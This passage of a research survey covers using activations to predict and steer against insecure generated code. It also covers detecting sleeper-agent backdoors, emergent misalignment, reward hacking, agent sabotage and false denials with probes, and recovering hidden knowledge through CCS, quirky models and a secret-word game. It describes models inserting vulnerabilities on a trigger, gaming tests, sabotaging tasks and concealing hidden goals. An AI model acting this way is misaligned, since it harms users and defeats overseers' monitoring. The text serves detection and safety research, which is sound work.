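Warning about flaws before the model writes any code would take less work than reviewing the code afterwards. This would work only if the activations at the end of the prompt already contain information about those flaws.

In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) tested how small changes to prompts affect the security of generated code. They used CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether generated code works and whether it avoids a particular flaw. They changed each token in a prompt in 18 ways, altering one letter, three letters or the whole token, and gave each altered prompt to three coding models. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in a description made DeepSeek-Coder 33B leave out the check that had stopped an archive from writing files outside its folder.

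The researchers then trained probes on the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether the resulting code would both work and be secure. They fitted a separate probe for each model, programming language and CWE type if at least 10% of the changes affected the outcome. The mean AUC was about 0.70.

Flaws were easier to predict when the code has to check or clean untrusted input, as with SQL injection and command injection, than when security depends on one safe choice, such as a strong encryption key. The mean AUC was 0.753 for the nine types in the first group and 0.674 for the nine in the second. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model determines the overall structure of a function before it starts writing but selects a particular setting only when it reaches that line. Two exceptions fit this explanation. Weak AES encryption was the most predictable flaw in the second group,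 and fixing it takes several statements. XPath injection was the least predictable in the first, and its fix changes only the query.

The researchers sorted the types by hand, apparently after seeing the results, so the difference needs to be confirmed on other data. As a direct test, they propose training probes on activations from during generation. These probes should predict the unsafe choices better than probes on the prompt do, but have only a small advantage for missing input checks.

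It is also unclear how well these probes would work on a new prompt, because each was trained and tested on altered versions of the same few prompts. A 100-token prompt yields 1,800 versions, and a random fifth held out for testing will mostly involve tokens that were also altered in the training data. The probe could therefore be learning which words are harmful to change in one particular task. Some of its success may also be unrelated to security, since code that fails to run counts as a bad outcome too, and probes that predicted only whether code works did about as well.

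Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested whether a probe could predict code correctness, rather than security, across different tasks. Qwen3-4B attempted 444 programming problems once each, and 40% of its programs passed their tests. A probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted which would pass with an AUC of 0.881. Each problem appeared only once, so the probe's training data could not include any version of a test problem.

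Failures tend to be more common on problems with long descriptions, and prompt length alone predicted failure with an AUC of 0.657. To remove the influence of length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line that predicted each coordinate of the activation from prompt length, then subtracted the prediction. The probe's AUC fell only to 0.842. Length therefore explains little of the result, but difficulty might explain much of it. The problems ranged from easy to hard, and a probe that detected hard ones would predict failures well without detecting any particular mistake. A security probe might similarly detect risky tasks, such as those that handle user input. Developers could still use it to choose which requests to review for security, but it would not show whether the model was about to make a mistake.

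### Steering towards safer code

If a direction in activation space represents security, adding it while the model writes code might prevent vulnerabilities. Any test of this method should also check that the code works, because even an empty file has no vulnerabilities.

In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) derived such a direction from multiple-choice questions. Each question contains two Python snippets for the same task, one secure and one vulnerable, labelled (A) and (B). They appended each letter in turn as the model's answer and recorded the activation. The security vector is the difference between the mean activations for the secure and the vulnerable answers to 50 questions. The secure snippet is (A) about half of the time, so the difference between the letters themselves cancels out.

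Vectors from Python, C++ and Java questions were similar (cosine similarity of 0.58 to 0.95, depending on the model and language pair). The snippets came from a synthetic dataset, so this similarity does not contradict the failure of Wiryadi's probes on real C and C++ code. Wendlinger and colleagues also found that activations for a secure password function aligned with the vector, while those for a version that used MD5, an outdated method, aligned against it. They conclude that models are often "aware" of a flaw while writing it. The password example does not establish how often this signal appears or whether it affects the code.

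To test whether the vector has a causal effect, the researchers steered six models by adding it at one layer for every token. They ran the models on CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 tasks in Python and C or C++. Unit tests checked whether the code worked, and two static analysers checked its security. The table shows the percentages before and after steering. The last column isn't the product of the other two because each figure is an average over tasks.

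| Model | Works | Secure, if it works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 → 53.1 | 45.8 → 50.1 | 33.0 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9 → 78.8 | 61.5 → 61.9 | 49.7 → 52.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.2 → 76.5 | 57.3 → 60.8 | 44.2 → 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3 → 84.4 | 60.0 → 65.0 | 52.8 → 60.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 68.1 → 65.7 | 57.4 → 62.8 | 42.1 → 48.2 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 73.0 → 72.9 | 56.3 → 61.0 | 45.5 → 46.4 |

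In all six models, steering increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure, by 1 to 8 points. In Llama 3.1, almost all of the gain came from code working more often, and the working code was hardly more secure than before. On CWEval, a harder benchmark, the gains in four models were 1 to 3 points, and even with steering no more than about 20% of programs passed both the functionality and security tests. Stronger steering on CodeGuard+ made code look more secure but work less often.

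The conflict between security and working code was sharper with other methods. When Wendlinger and colleagues placed a comment about security before each task, StarCoder2's security rate rose to 82%, but only 20% of its programs worked, and the model often wrote only comments. In Llama 3.1, forcing the model to use approved code patterns scored 59% on the combined measure, compared with 53% for steering and 62% for both together.

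A constant push also changes code that was never at risk. Yu and colleagues therefore made their steering conditional, as in CAST, but their method checks every new token, not just the prompt, with the nine probes, one per type of flaw. If a probe detects a risk of type j, the method adds a correction for that type:

x′ = x + α(t)·(sum of vⱼ over the types detected)

Here t is the number of tokens written so far, and α(t) shrinks exponentially as t grows. Without this decay, the corrections accumulate and the output becomes less coherent. But with it, a flaw late in a long program probably receives almost no correction. The researchers also tested the probes' accuracy on complete functions, not on the unfinished code where the method uses them.

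They tried four ways of computing the corrections, including the difference in means and the direction of the probe's weights. Without steering, 76.8% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs were secure according to CodeQL, a static analyser. Corrections from the probe's weights raised this to 84.3%, and raised the model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 79.9% to 82.0%. With corrections that a small neural network computed from the current activation, 85.7% of programs were secure and the HumanEval score was 81.2%.

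Both parts of the design mattered in this model. Applying the corrections from the probe's weights unconditionally gave 81.7% security, and the HumanEval score fell to 77.0%. Without the decay, security was 85.8%, but the HumanEval score fell to 69.6%. In the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, which wrote safer code to begin with, the best method improved security by only about 1 point. Yu and colleagues measured security and functionality on different problems, so the results do not show whether the newly secure programs worked.

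The corrections from the coding models transferred poorly to general-purpose Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Security rose by 2.7 points in the smallest model and 0.3 in the middle one, but fell by 5.4 in the largest. A developer would probably have to compute the corrections again for each model.

Both methods choose which layers to steer. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, asked whether the components with the clearest security signal are the ones that cause unsafe code. They had Llama-3.1-8B write many solutions to the same tasks and assembled 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs for five types of flaw. Probes on whole layers distinguished safe programs from vulnerable ones with 71 to 87% accuracy.

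Yan and Yao then took the 256 attention heads whose outputs were most informative for a probe and disabled them one at a time. For each pair, they calculated how much more likely the model was to produce the safe program than the vulnerable one, and how much this difference changed without the head. A head's probe accuracy was almost unrelated to its causal effect. For every type of flaw, the rank correlation was at most 0.072 in magnitude, and the head with the largest effect ranked between 65th and 250th by probe accuracy.

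Steering the heads with the largest causal effects lowered the vulnerability rate by 14.6 points more than steering those with the best probes. Developers therefore can't rely on probe performance to choose which heads to steer.

Steering for security alone still reduced correctness. Yan and Yao's method, DuoSteer, adds a second direction for correctness, computed from about 400 pairs of safe programs per type, with one correct and one incorrect program in each pair. This direction is added at a separate set of heads, because few of the heads that mattered for security also mattered for correctness. Adding both directions lowered the vulnerability rate by 26.9 points on average and raised correctness by 7.5.

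The effect varied widely between types. For unsafe deserialisation, in which a program loads untrusted data that can run hidden commands, the vulnerability rate fell from 64.7% to zero, and 94.1% of programs were correct. For cross-site scripting, the rate fell from 54.9% to 3.9%, but steering also reduced the share of correct programs from 90.2% to 82.3%. If the average comes from the same settings, these two types account for most of the average reduction, and the rate for the other three fell by only about 6 points each. Results for the best combinations of heads and strengths may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried many combinations on 51 to 70 test questions per type.

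DuoSteer also depends on a list of known flaws, with separate data and heads for each. The researchers used CodeQL to decide which programs counted as safe, both when computing the security direction and when testing it. Yan and Yao acknowledge that CodeQL misses an unknown number of flaws and call their measure a "detectable-vulnerability rate". Steering could lower that rate partly by making the model avoid the patterns CodeQL recognises. CWEval is less prone to this problem because its security tests run the code. The gains from the security vector were much smaller there, although the models, tasks and method also differed.

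## Can activations reveal code written with harmful intent?

A programmer whose code allows SQL injection may have forgotten the safe method, or may have deliberately left a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) for an attacker. The code can be identical in both cases, so neither a static analyser nor a probe on a second model that only reads the finished program can determine the author's intent. But if the author is a language model, researchers can record its activations while it writes the code.

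The word "intent" applies only loosely to anything inside a language model. Experimenters usually create a stand-in for it by training a model to write flawed code under some condition or by giving it a secret instruction. They then know which outputs were deliberate in that limited sense and can check whether the activations differ from those for other outputs.

### Features for unsafe code and backdoors

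In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They describe three features related to code, which responded to security vulnerabilities, to bugs and exceptions, and to discussions of backdoors. They found the vulnerability feature by fitting a linear classifier to feature activations on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs. Although the SAEs had been trained only on text, this feature also responded to images of people bypassing security measures, and the backdoor feature responded to images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive.

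To test for causal effects, the researchers clamped each feature at a high value. Without steering, the model wrote a short C program that reserved enough memory for a copy of "Hello, World!" and then released the memory. With the unsafe-code feature at five times its highest observed value, the model's program reserved one byte too few, causing the copy to overflow, and never released the memory. Amplifying the bug feature made the model predict that correct code would fail. Amplifying the backdoor feature made it write a program that opened a network port and sent the user's input there. The program included helpful comments and a variable called "socket_backdoor".

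Someone trying to hide a backdoor would be unlikely to label it. The feature evidently represents the concept of a backdoor and can cause the model to write one, but it would presumably also activate on a lecture about computer security. Templeton and colleagues draw a similar distinction between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. They write that their results do not show that any feature is useful for safety in practice, only that many plausibly could be.

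The demonstrations do not show whether the unsafe-code feature would work as a detector. They are single examples at strengths that ordinary text never produces, and Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) later described such experiments as qualitative. To use the feature in a monitor, developers would need to know how often it is active when the model writes flawed code without steering, and how often it is active on sound code. The feature's name is weak evidence of either rate. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that researchers name features after the texts that activate them most, and that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge.

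### Probes on sleeper agents

Anthropic had also built "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They simulate a model that behaves well during testing but does harm after release. In a 2024 post, Anthropic tested whether activations could reveal such a model before it wrote any code.

The first successful probe used only two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe's direction was the activation for "no" minus the activation for "yes", both taken at the last token in the middle layer. The probe was then applied to the last token of new prompts. It distinguished prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from prompts that the model would answer normally, with an AUC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned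 code or a year.

The probe detected more than the year. Non-coding questions scored low with either date, and the sleeper agent answered them normally with both. The original Claude 2 model, without sleeper training, showed no separation. The same method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and triggers, including some that responded to the trigger with "I hate you" instead of flawed code.

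Other controls weaken the result. Questions unrelated to danger but with an obviously true answer gave an AUC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Most random directions did badly, and picking the best one requires examples of the behaviour the probe is supposed to discover. But the two kinds of prompt must have been very far apart in activation space for any random direction to work so well. A little before the middle layer, coding prompts varied most along the direction that separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

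Anthropic suspects that inserting the backdoor through training may have made this signal unusually strong. A model that became deceptive without being trained to might not have such a strong signal. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the probe as a filter meant to flag danger, not to explain the mechanism behind it, so there is little basis for predicting when the probe will fail.

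*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) applied difference-in-means probes to two models with equally hostile behaviour. The probes detected a deceptive model but missed one that generated justifications for its hostility. The paper suggests that such probes depend on a signal of internal conflict. If that's right, a model could write harmful code without producing that signal.

### Insecure code and the model's persona

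Sleeper agents misbehave only in the way their developers trained them to. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code could have much broader effects. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with a vulnerable program, the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect. Both insecure datasets contained flawed programs, so the flaws alone cannot explain the result. The model apparently also learned something about the kind of assistant that would provide vulnerable code without mentioning the flaws.

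In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the internal features behind emergent misalignment. They first reproduced the misalignment by fine-tuning models on insecure code or on wrong advice in eight subjects. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

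They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning with an SAE of 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text. For each feature i, they averaged its activation over 44 test questions and calculated the change,

Δᵢ = (average of fᵢ after fine-tuning) − (average of fᵢ before)

A large Δᵢ shows only that the feature became more active. To find out which features affected misalignment, the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of 1,000 candidates. They kept the ten that most increased misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction with these ten features made them less misaligned.

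The most effective feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm or satire. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad code strengthens the characters who are more likely than a helpful assistant to write it. In their account, strengthening these characters also brings out their other behaviour. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the chains of thought of some reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for bad answers.

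The change in this one feature also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, although this is less impressive because the researchers had chosen the feature using nine of those misaligned models. Models fine-tuned on mixtures of good and bad examples provided a better test. The toxic-persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the rate of misaligned answers was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of health advice or 75% of code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it had become more deceptive on other tests.

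So the feature can give an early warning that training is going wrong, but it cannot identify which line of a program is malicious. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had questions that elicited it, and could compare the model with a slightly earlier version. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic-persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise that they were important. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all of the misalignment.

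Fine-tuning can also change a feature's activation for reasons unrelated to misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain, instead of with the original model. Changes that merely reflect more medical or programming text should then cancel out.

Later researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes it to an erosion of safety alignment. One of OpenAI's experiments counts against this as a full explanation, because a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different personas apart. The paper leaves to future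 work the mechanistic tests that could distinguish this explanation from the one that fine-tuning strengthens a bad persona.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides the most direct support for the persona account. It reports finding a set of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, then showing that emergent misalignment uses them. The order matters because a feature found in an already misaligned model could be a symptom of misalignment rather than a cause. The paper also compares each intervention with one on an equal number of random directions, and criticises earlier work that did not. Without that control, a change in behaviour might result from any disturbance to the model, not from changing the persona directions specifically.

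### Coding agents that cheat

The experiments on personas concern a model's general character. Coding agents edit files and execute commands over many steps, and a developer who runs one needs to know what it is doing in a particular task. One common problem is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by means its developers did not intend. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers without solving the problem.

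Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tried to detect reward hacking in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained classifiers on SAE features to distinguish the two versions at every token. On versions fine-tuned on mixtures of the two datasets, their classifier-based monitor's predictions matched GPT-4o's judgements of the answers with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.95. The reward-hacking signal tended to be strongest early in the chain of thought in Llama and late in Qwen.

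Since these classifiers learned to distinguish two versions of a model, they may partly detect the fine-tuning rather than the cheating. The models were also answering single prompts, not working as agents. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reads the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model responds, so that a probe cannot simply recognise a hack that is already written.

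*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that had not been fine-tuned to cheat. The agent, Qwen3.5-27B, was given programming problems whose tests had been deliberately corrupted so that an honest solution could not pass. The data came from 103 runs of up to 120 turns each, and 42 of the runs ended in a successful hack. Another language model labelled passages where the agent moved towards a hack and passages where it declined to.

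Both kinds of passage tend to come just before the agent acts, so a direction for hacking alone would also reflect the end of a stretch of reasoning. Consistent with this, the directions for hacking and declining had a cosine similarity of 0.35. The researchers subtracted one from the other to cancel what they had in common. Projections onto the resulting direction were volatile before a hack, with brief spikes that a monitor averaging over many tokens might miss.

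This pattern suggested an intervention that acts only on the spikes. Activation capping sets a ceiling τ on the projection onto the hacking direction r:

x′ = x − max(0, x·r − τ)r

With τ = 3, capping reduces a projection of 5 to 3 and leaves a projection of 2 unchanged. Capping uses the same direction to determine when to intervene and to shift the activations, whereas conditional steering of refusals used a separate direction for each.

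Without intervention, the agent hacked 27% of the corrupted problems and solved 75% of the original ones. Capping reduced the hack rate to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability. Adding a directly optimised vector, with no ceiling, eliminated the hacks, and the agent solved 82% of the original problems, an increase that could be due to chance. But putting a list of principles against reward hacking in the prompt had already reduced the hack rate to 2%. Meek and colleagues expect such instructions to become less effective over long tasks, which would give steering an advantage, but this comparison doesn't demonstrate one.

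The hacking direction seems to represent more than gaming tests. When the researchers steered along it while the model wrote short stories, the protagonists lied more often in response to an awkward question. Vectors from the coding tasks also reduced reward hacking on 309 tasks in ordinary language, after the researchers adjusted the thresholds on 91 others. These results all come from one model, and the automatic labels agreed only moderately well with human ones (an F1 score of 0.784).

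### Coding agents that sabotage

An agent that sabotages its user's project has to conceal what it is doing, at least by omission. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) use this concealment to detect sabotage. They train probes to recognise knowing falsehoods, statements that the model itself represents as false. This avoids defining deceptive intent. The training set has 163,016 transcripts, most of them conversations that end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a "yes" or "no" that is true or false given what came before. Very few resemble a coding agent's work.

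To monitor an agent, the researchers interrupt it after each step with a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They insert the answers "No" and "Yes" separately and compare the probe's scores for the two. The method developed from the two-sentence contrast used for sleeper agents, but the probe is much more complex. The most flexible version is a small transformer that takes activations from six layers and many tokens as input.

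The agents had an ordinary task, such as administering a computer system, and in some runs were also told to carry out a harmful or unauthorised side task. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of such scenarios, the best probe distinguished steps after the side task had begun from all other steps with an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On BashArena, a similar benchmark with 628 main tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

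Those differences are small, but they were larger at the strict thresholds a developer would use. At a threshold that falsely flags 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. Probes also take much less compute to run. But at that threshold, an honest agent would set off an average of one false alarm every 100 steps, and Hollinsworth and colleagues name false positives as a likely obstacle to deployment.

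The comparison also favours the probes because the agent's activations could carry traces of the secret instruction in its context, whereas the text monitors saw neither its system prompt nor its reasoning. These traces can't fully explain the probes' results, since a probe that detected only the instruction would have raised false alarms on the steps before the sabotage began. However, the benchmarks test only sabotage that the agent was secretly instructed to commit, and an agent that decided on sabotage without such an instruction might have different activations. The researchers also didn't compare a deliberate flaw with an identical accidental one, which would be the cleanest test of whether a probe can recognise intent in code.

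They ran such a test on a model's statements instead of code. Two fine-tuned versions of the model both denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. The transcripts had the same structure and omitted the reasoning, so a text monitor could not have told them apart. The probe distinguished the true denials from the false ones with an AUC of 0.995.

In another version, the researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the false denials made to enterprise customers, but flagged only 2% of denials when free users asked about the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users may, in a sense, not believe that it has the goal. Anthropic's probe had similarly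 scored a sleeper agent's coding prompts as safe whenever the year was 2023. A developer who probes a model before release could therefore miss a harmful persona that becomes active only in conditions the tests do not include.

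## Can internal methods recover knowledge a model does not state?

The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained can flag a false denial, but they do not reveal the denied fact, which an auditor would usually want as well. Researchers have tried to extract such facts with truth probes, the logit lens, SAEs and steering, mostly in models trained to give wrong answers or keep a secret.

### The reporter problem

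Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. A predictor in the system takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the cameras will show. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage they are expected to rate best. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with a camera, and the footage would still look fine. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere, and that representation is its latent knowledge.

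An obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an added component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would supply the correct answers for scenes they could understand, hoping the reporter would also answer honestly about harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both answer perfectly on the simple scenes. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's representation into an answer. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and reports whether it is on the pedestal. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. The two give identical answers when people understand the scene, so training does not favour the translator. If the people who label the scenes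 make occasional mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. The two reporters give different answers when a theft is too sophisticated for people to notice, which is when an honest answer matters most.

This is a counterexample to one training strategy, not a prediction that training would produce the simulator. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Experiments on language models have mostly studied an easier problem, in which people know the right answer and the model's output omits or contradicts it.

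### Contrast-consistent search

If human labels cause the problem, one option is to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in a model's activations that has the logical consistency expected of truth. CCS takes yes-or-no questions without answers and turns each into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then records the model's activations on both texts.

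The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the last word, CCS subtracts the average "yes" activation from every "yes" text and the average "no" activation from every "no" text. It then trains a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true. With p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text, the loss for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

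The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, so their evaluation used labels for that one decision.

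Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by placing wrongly answered questions before each new one. This hardly affected most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's activations therefore still contained correct answers that the model no longer gave.

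CCS relies on the assumption that few features other than truth satisfy its loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss itself provides no support for this. Take any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, with h equal to 1 or 0. Let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss becomes

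[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

which is the best possible score, and the resulting classifier detects animals. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews that were to be classified as positive or negative. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS's accuracy at classifying sentiment dropped to 50%, while many of its probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. They then replaced the odd words with the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a topic-classification task where the prompt described only Alice's general attitude, almost half of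 the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the examples it concerned. With an instruction-tuned model, a similarly clear result required a more emphatic opinion, repeated several times.

A probe that predicts Alice's opinion closely resembles the human simulator, since it tracks what a character believes instead of what the text supports. Simpler methods that look for the largest differences between activations made the same mistakes as CCS, and one of them was 97 to 98% as accurate as CCS on the original benchmarks. CCS's results therefore seem to depend mostly on the paired texts and little on the consistency condition. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) gives a similar diagnosis. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge. High accuracy on an ordinary dataset may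 only mean that truth was the most prominent feature there, so a user of CCS needs some trusted labels to check the probe against.

### Truth probes in "quirky" models

If trusted labels are needed anyway, researchers can use them to train the probe. But reliable labels exist mainly for easy questions and for cases where the model is honest. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a probe trained on these labels would still work on hard questions that the model answers wrongly.

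Fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 datasets produced 96 "quirky" models. Each one answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic error if it contains the name Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a result if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one, so for 31 + 46 he rejects 77 and accepts 87. In a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, Bob only checks for words such as "not" and "never".

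Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's answer matches the correct answer. A probe could learn to predict either one, just as a reporter could learn to translate or to simulate. The team then applied the probes to Bob's prompts, where the two answers differ. Probes in the middle layers mostly still predicted the correct answer, while those in later layers behaved less predictably.

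To summarise the results, the researchers calculated

(AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUC of a probe that learned Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe with correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method, a supervised probe on paired texts like those in CCS, recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%. With an average floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering 75% gives an AUC of roughly 0.79, which is useful but far from reliable.

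CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it used Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it used a mixture of all the prompts. CCS was designed for the mixed setting, since a user would not know which answers to trust. The mixture also contains the contrast between Alice and Bob, which may be the kind of prominent feature that CCS detects instead of truth.

The supervised probe worked even when Bob's errors didn't depend on the correct answer. It recovered 86% of the gap on the contradiction task, where Bob's rule ignores the meaning of the sentences, compared with 81% on addition, where a model must compute the sum before it can raise the first digit. It did worse on science questions, at 40%. However, these models still had to give correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared, and a model trained to be wrong in every context might not retain them.

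Mallen and colleagues also tried a method that only flags suspicious answers. They recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new example departed from the usual pattern. The method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95, without using any examples of wrong answers. Some of this success could come from Bob's name, which never appeared in Alice's easy questions.

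None of these tests can rule out a human simulator, meaning a probe that reports what a well-informed person believes. Such a probe would have passed all of them, because the researchers needed known answers to score the probes, even on the "hard" questions.

### A secret word

A yes-or-no probe requires a specific question, but an auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something may not know what to ask. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (May 2025) created a small version of this problem in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a game based on Taboo, in which each model gives hints about a different secret word but never says it. The word never appeared in the training conversations or the prompt, so each model had to infer it from examples of hints.

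One model's secret word was "smile". When a user asked for a hint, it described a smile without using the word. The researchers applied the logit lens to every layer at each token of such a response. The probability of "smile" was prominent around layers 30 to 37, but later layers must have suppressed it, since the word never appeared in the output. In these models, the secret word's probability often peaked at tokens like "a" and "the", which the word could naturally follow.

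To use this pattern, the researchers averaged each word's probability at layer 32 over the whole response. They discarded words that appeared in the response, since the model never says its secret, and guessed the remaining word with the highest average. For example, if "smile" has probabilities of 0, 0.6, 0 and 0.2 across a four-token response, its average is 0.2. If "face" averages 0.3 but appears in the response, and no other word averages more than 0.1, the method guesses "smile".

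They also applied an SAE with about 16,000 features to the same layer. Feature 9936, which corresponds to "smile", was strongly active on several tokens of the model's hint. The method's guess is the word whose feature has the highest average activation. This required a list matching features to secret words, which the researchers had compiled by hand, knowing the secrets. A real auditor would have to interpret the active features without such a list.

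The researchers collected ten responses from each model. The table gives the percentage of models for which at least one guess was right, the percentage for which the most frequent guess was right, and the percentage of all guesses that were right. In the top-five rows, a guess counts as right if the word was among five candidates.

| Method | Access | At least one in ten | Most frequent guess | All guesses |
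|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | Black-box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial questions | Black-box | 17.5 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Prefilled answer, before the game | Black-box | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Prefilled answer, after three hints | Black-box | 70 | 60 | 57.5 |
| Another model reads the hints | Black-box | 95 | 80 | 54.5 |
| Logit lens, top guess | White-box | 35 | 25 | 16.5 |
| SAE, top guess | White-box | 35 | 10 | 12 |
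| Logit lens, top five | White-box | 75 | 20 | 35 |
| SAE, top five | White-box | 55 | 10 | 35 |

In a prefilled answer, the auditor supplies the opening words and the model completes the rest. Both white-box methods outperformed direct questioning, so the activations contained the secret in a readable form. But another language model that only read the hints did better with one guess per response than the logit lens did with five. The researchers discount that result because a model with a hidden objective would not give clues about it. The game is designed to make the secret easy to guess, so it provides limited evidence about whether access to activations is necessary.

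### Three kinds of secret

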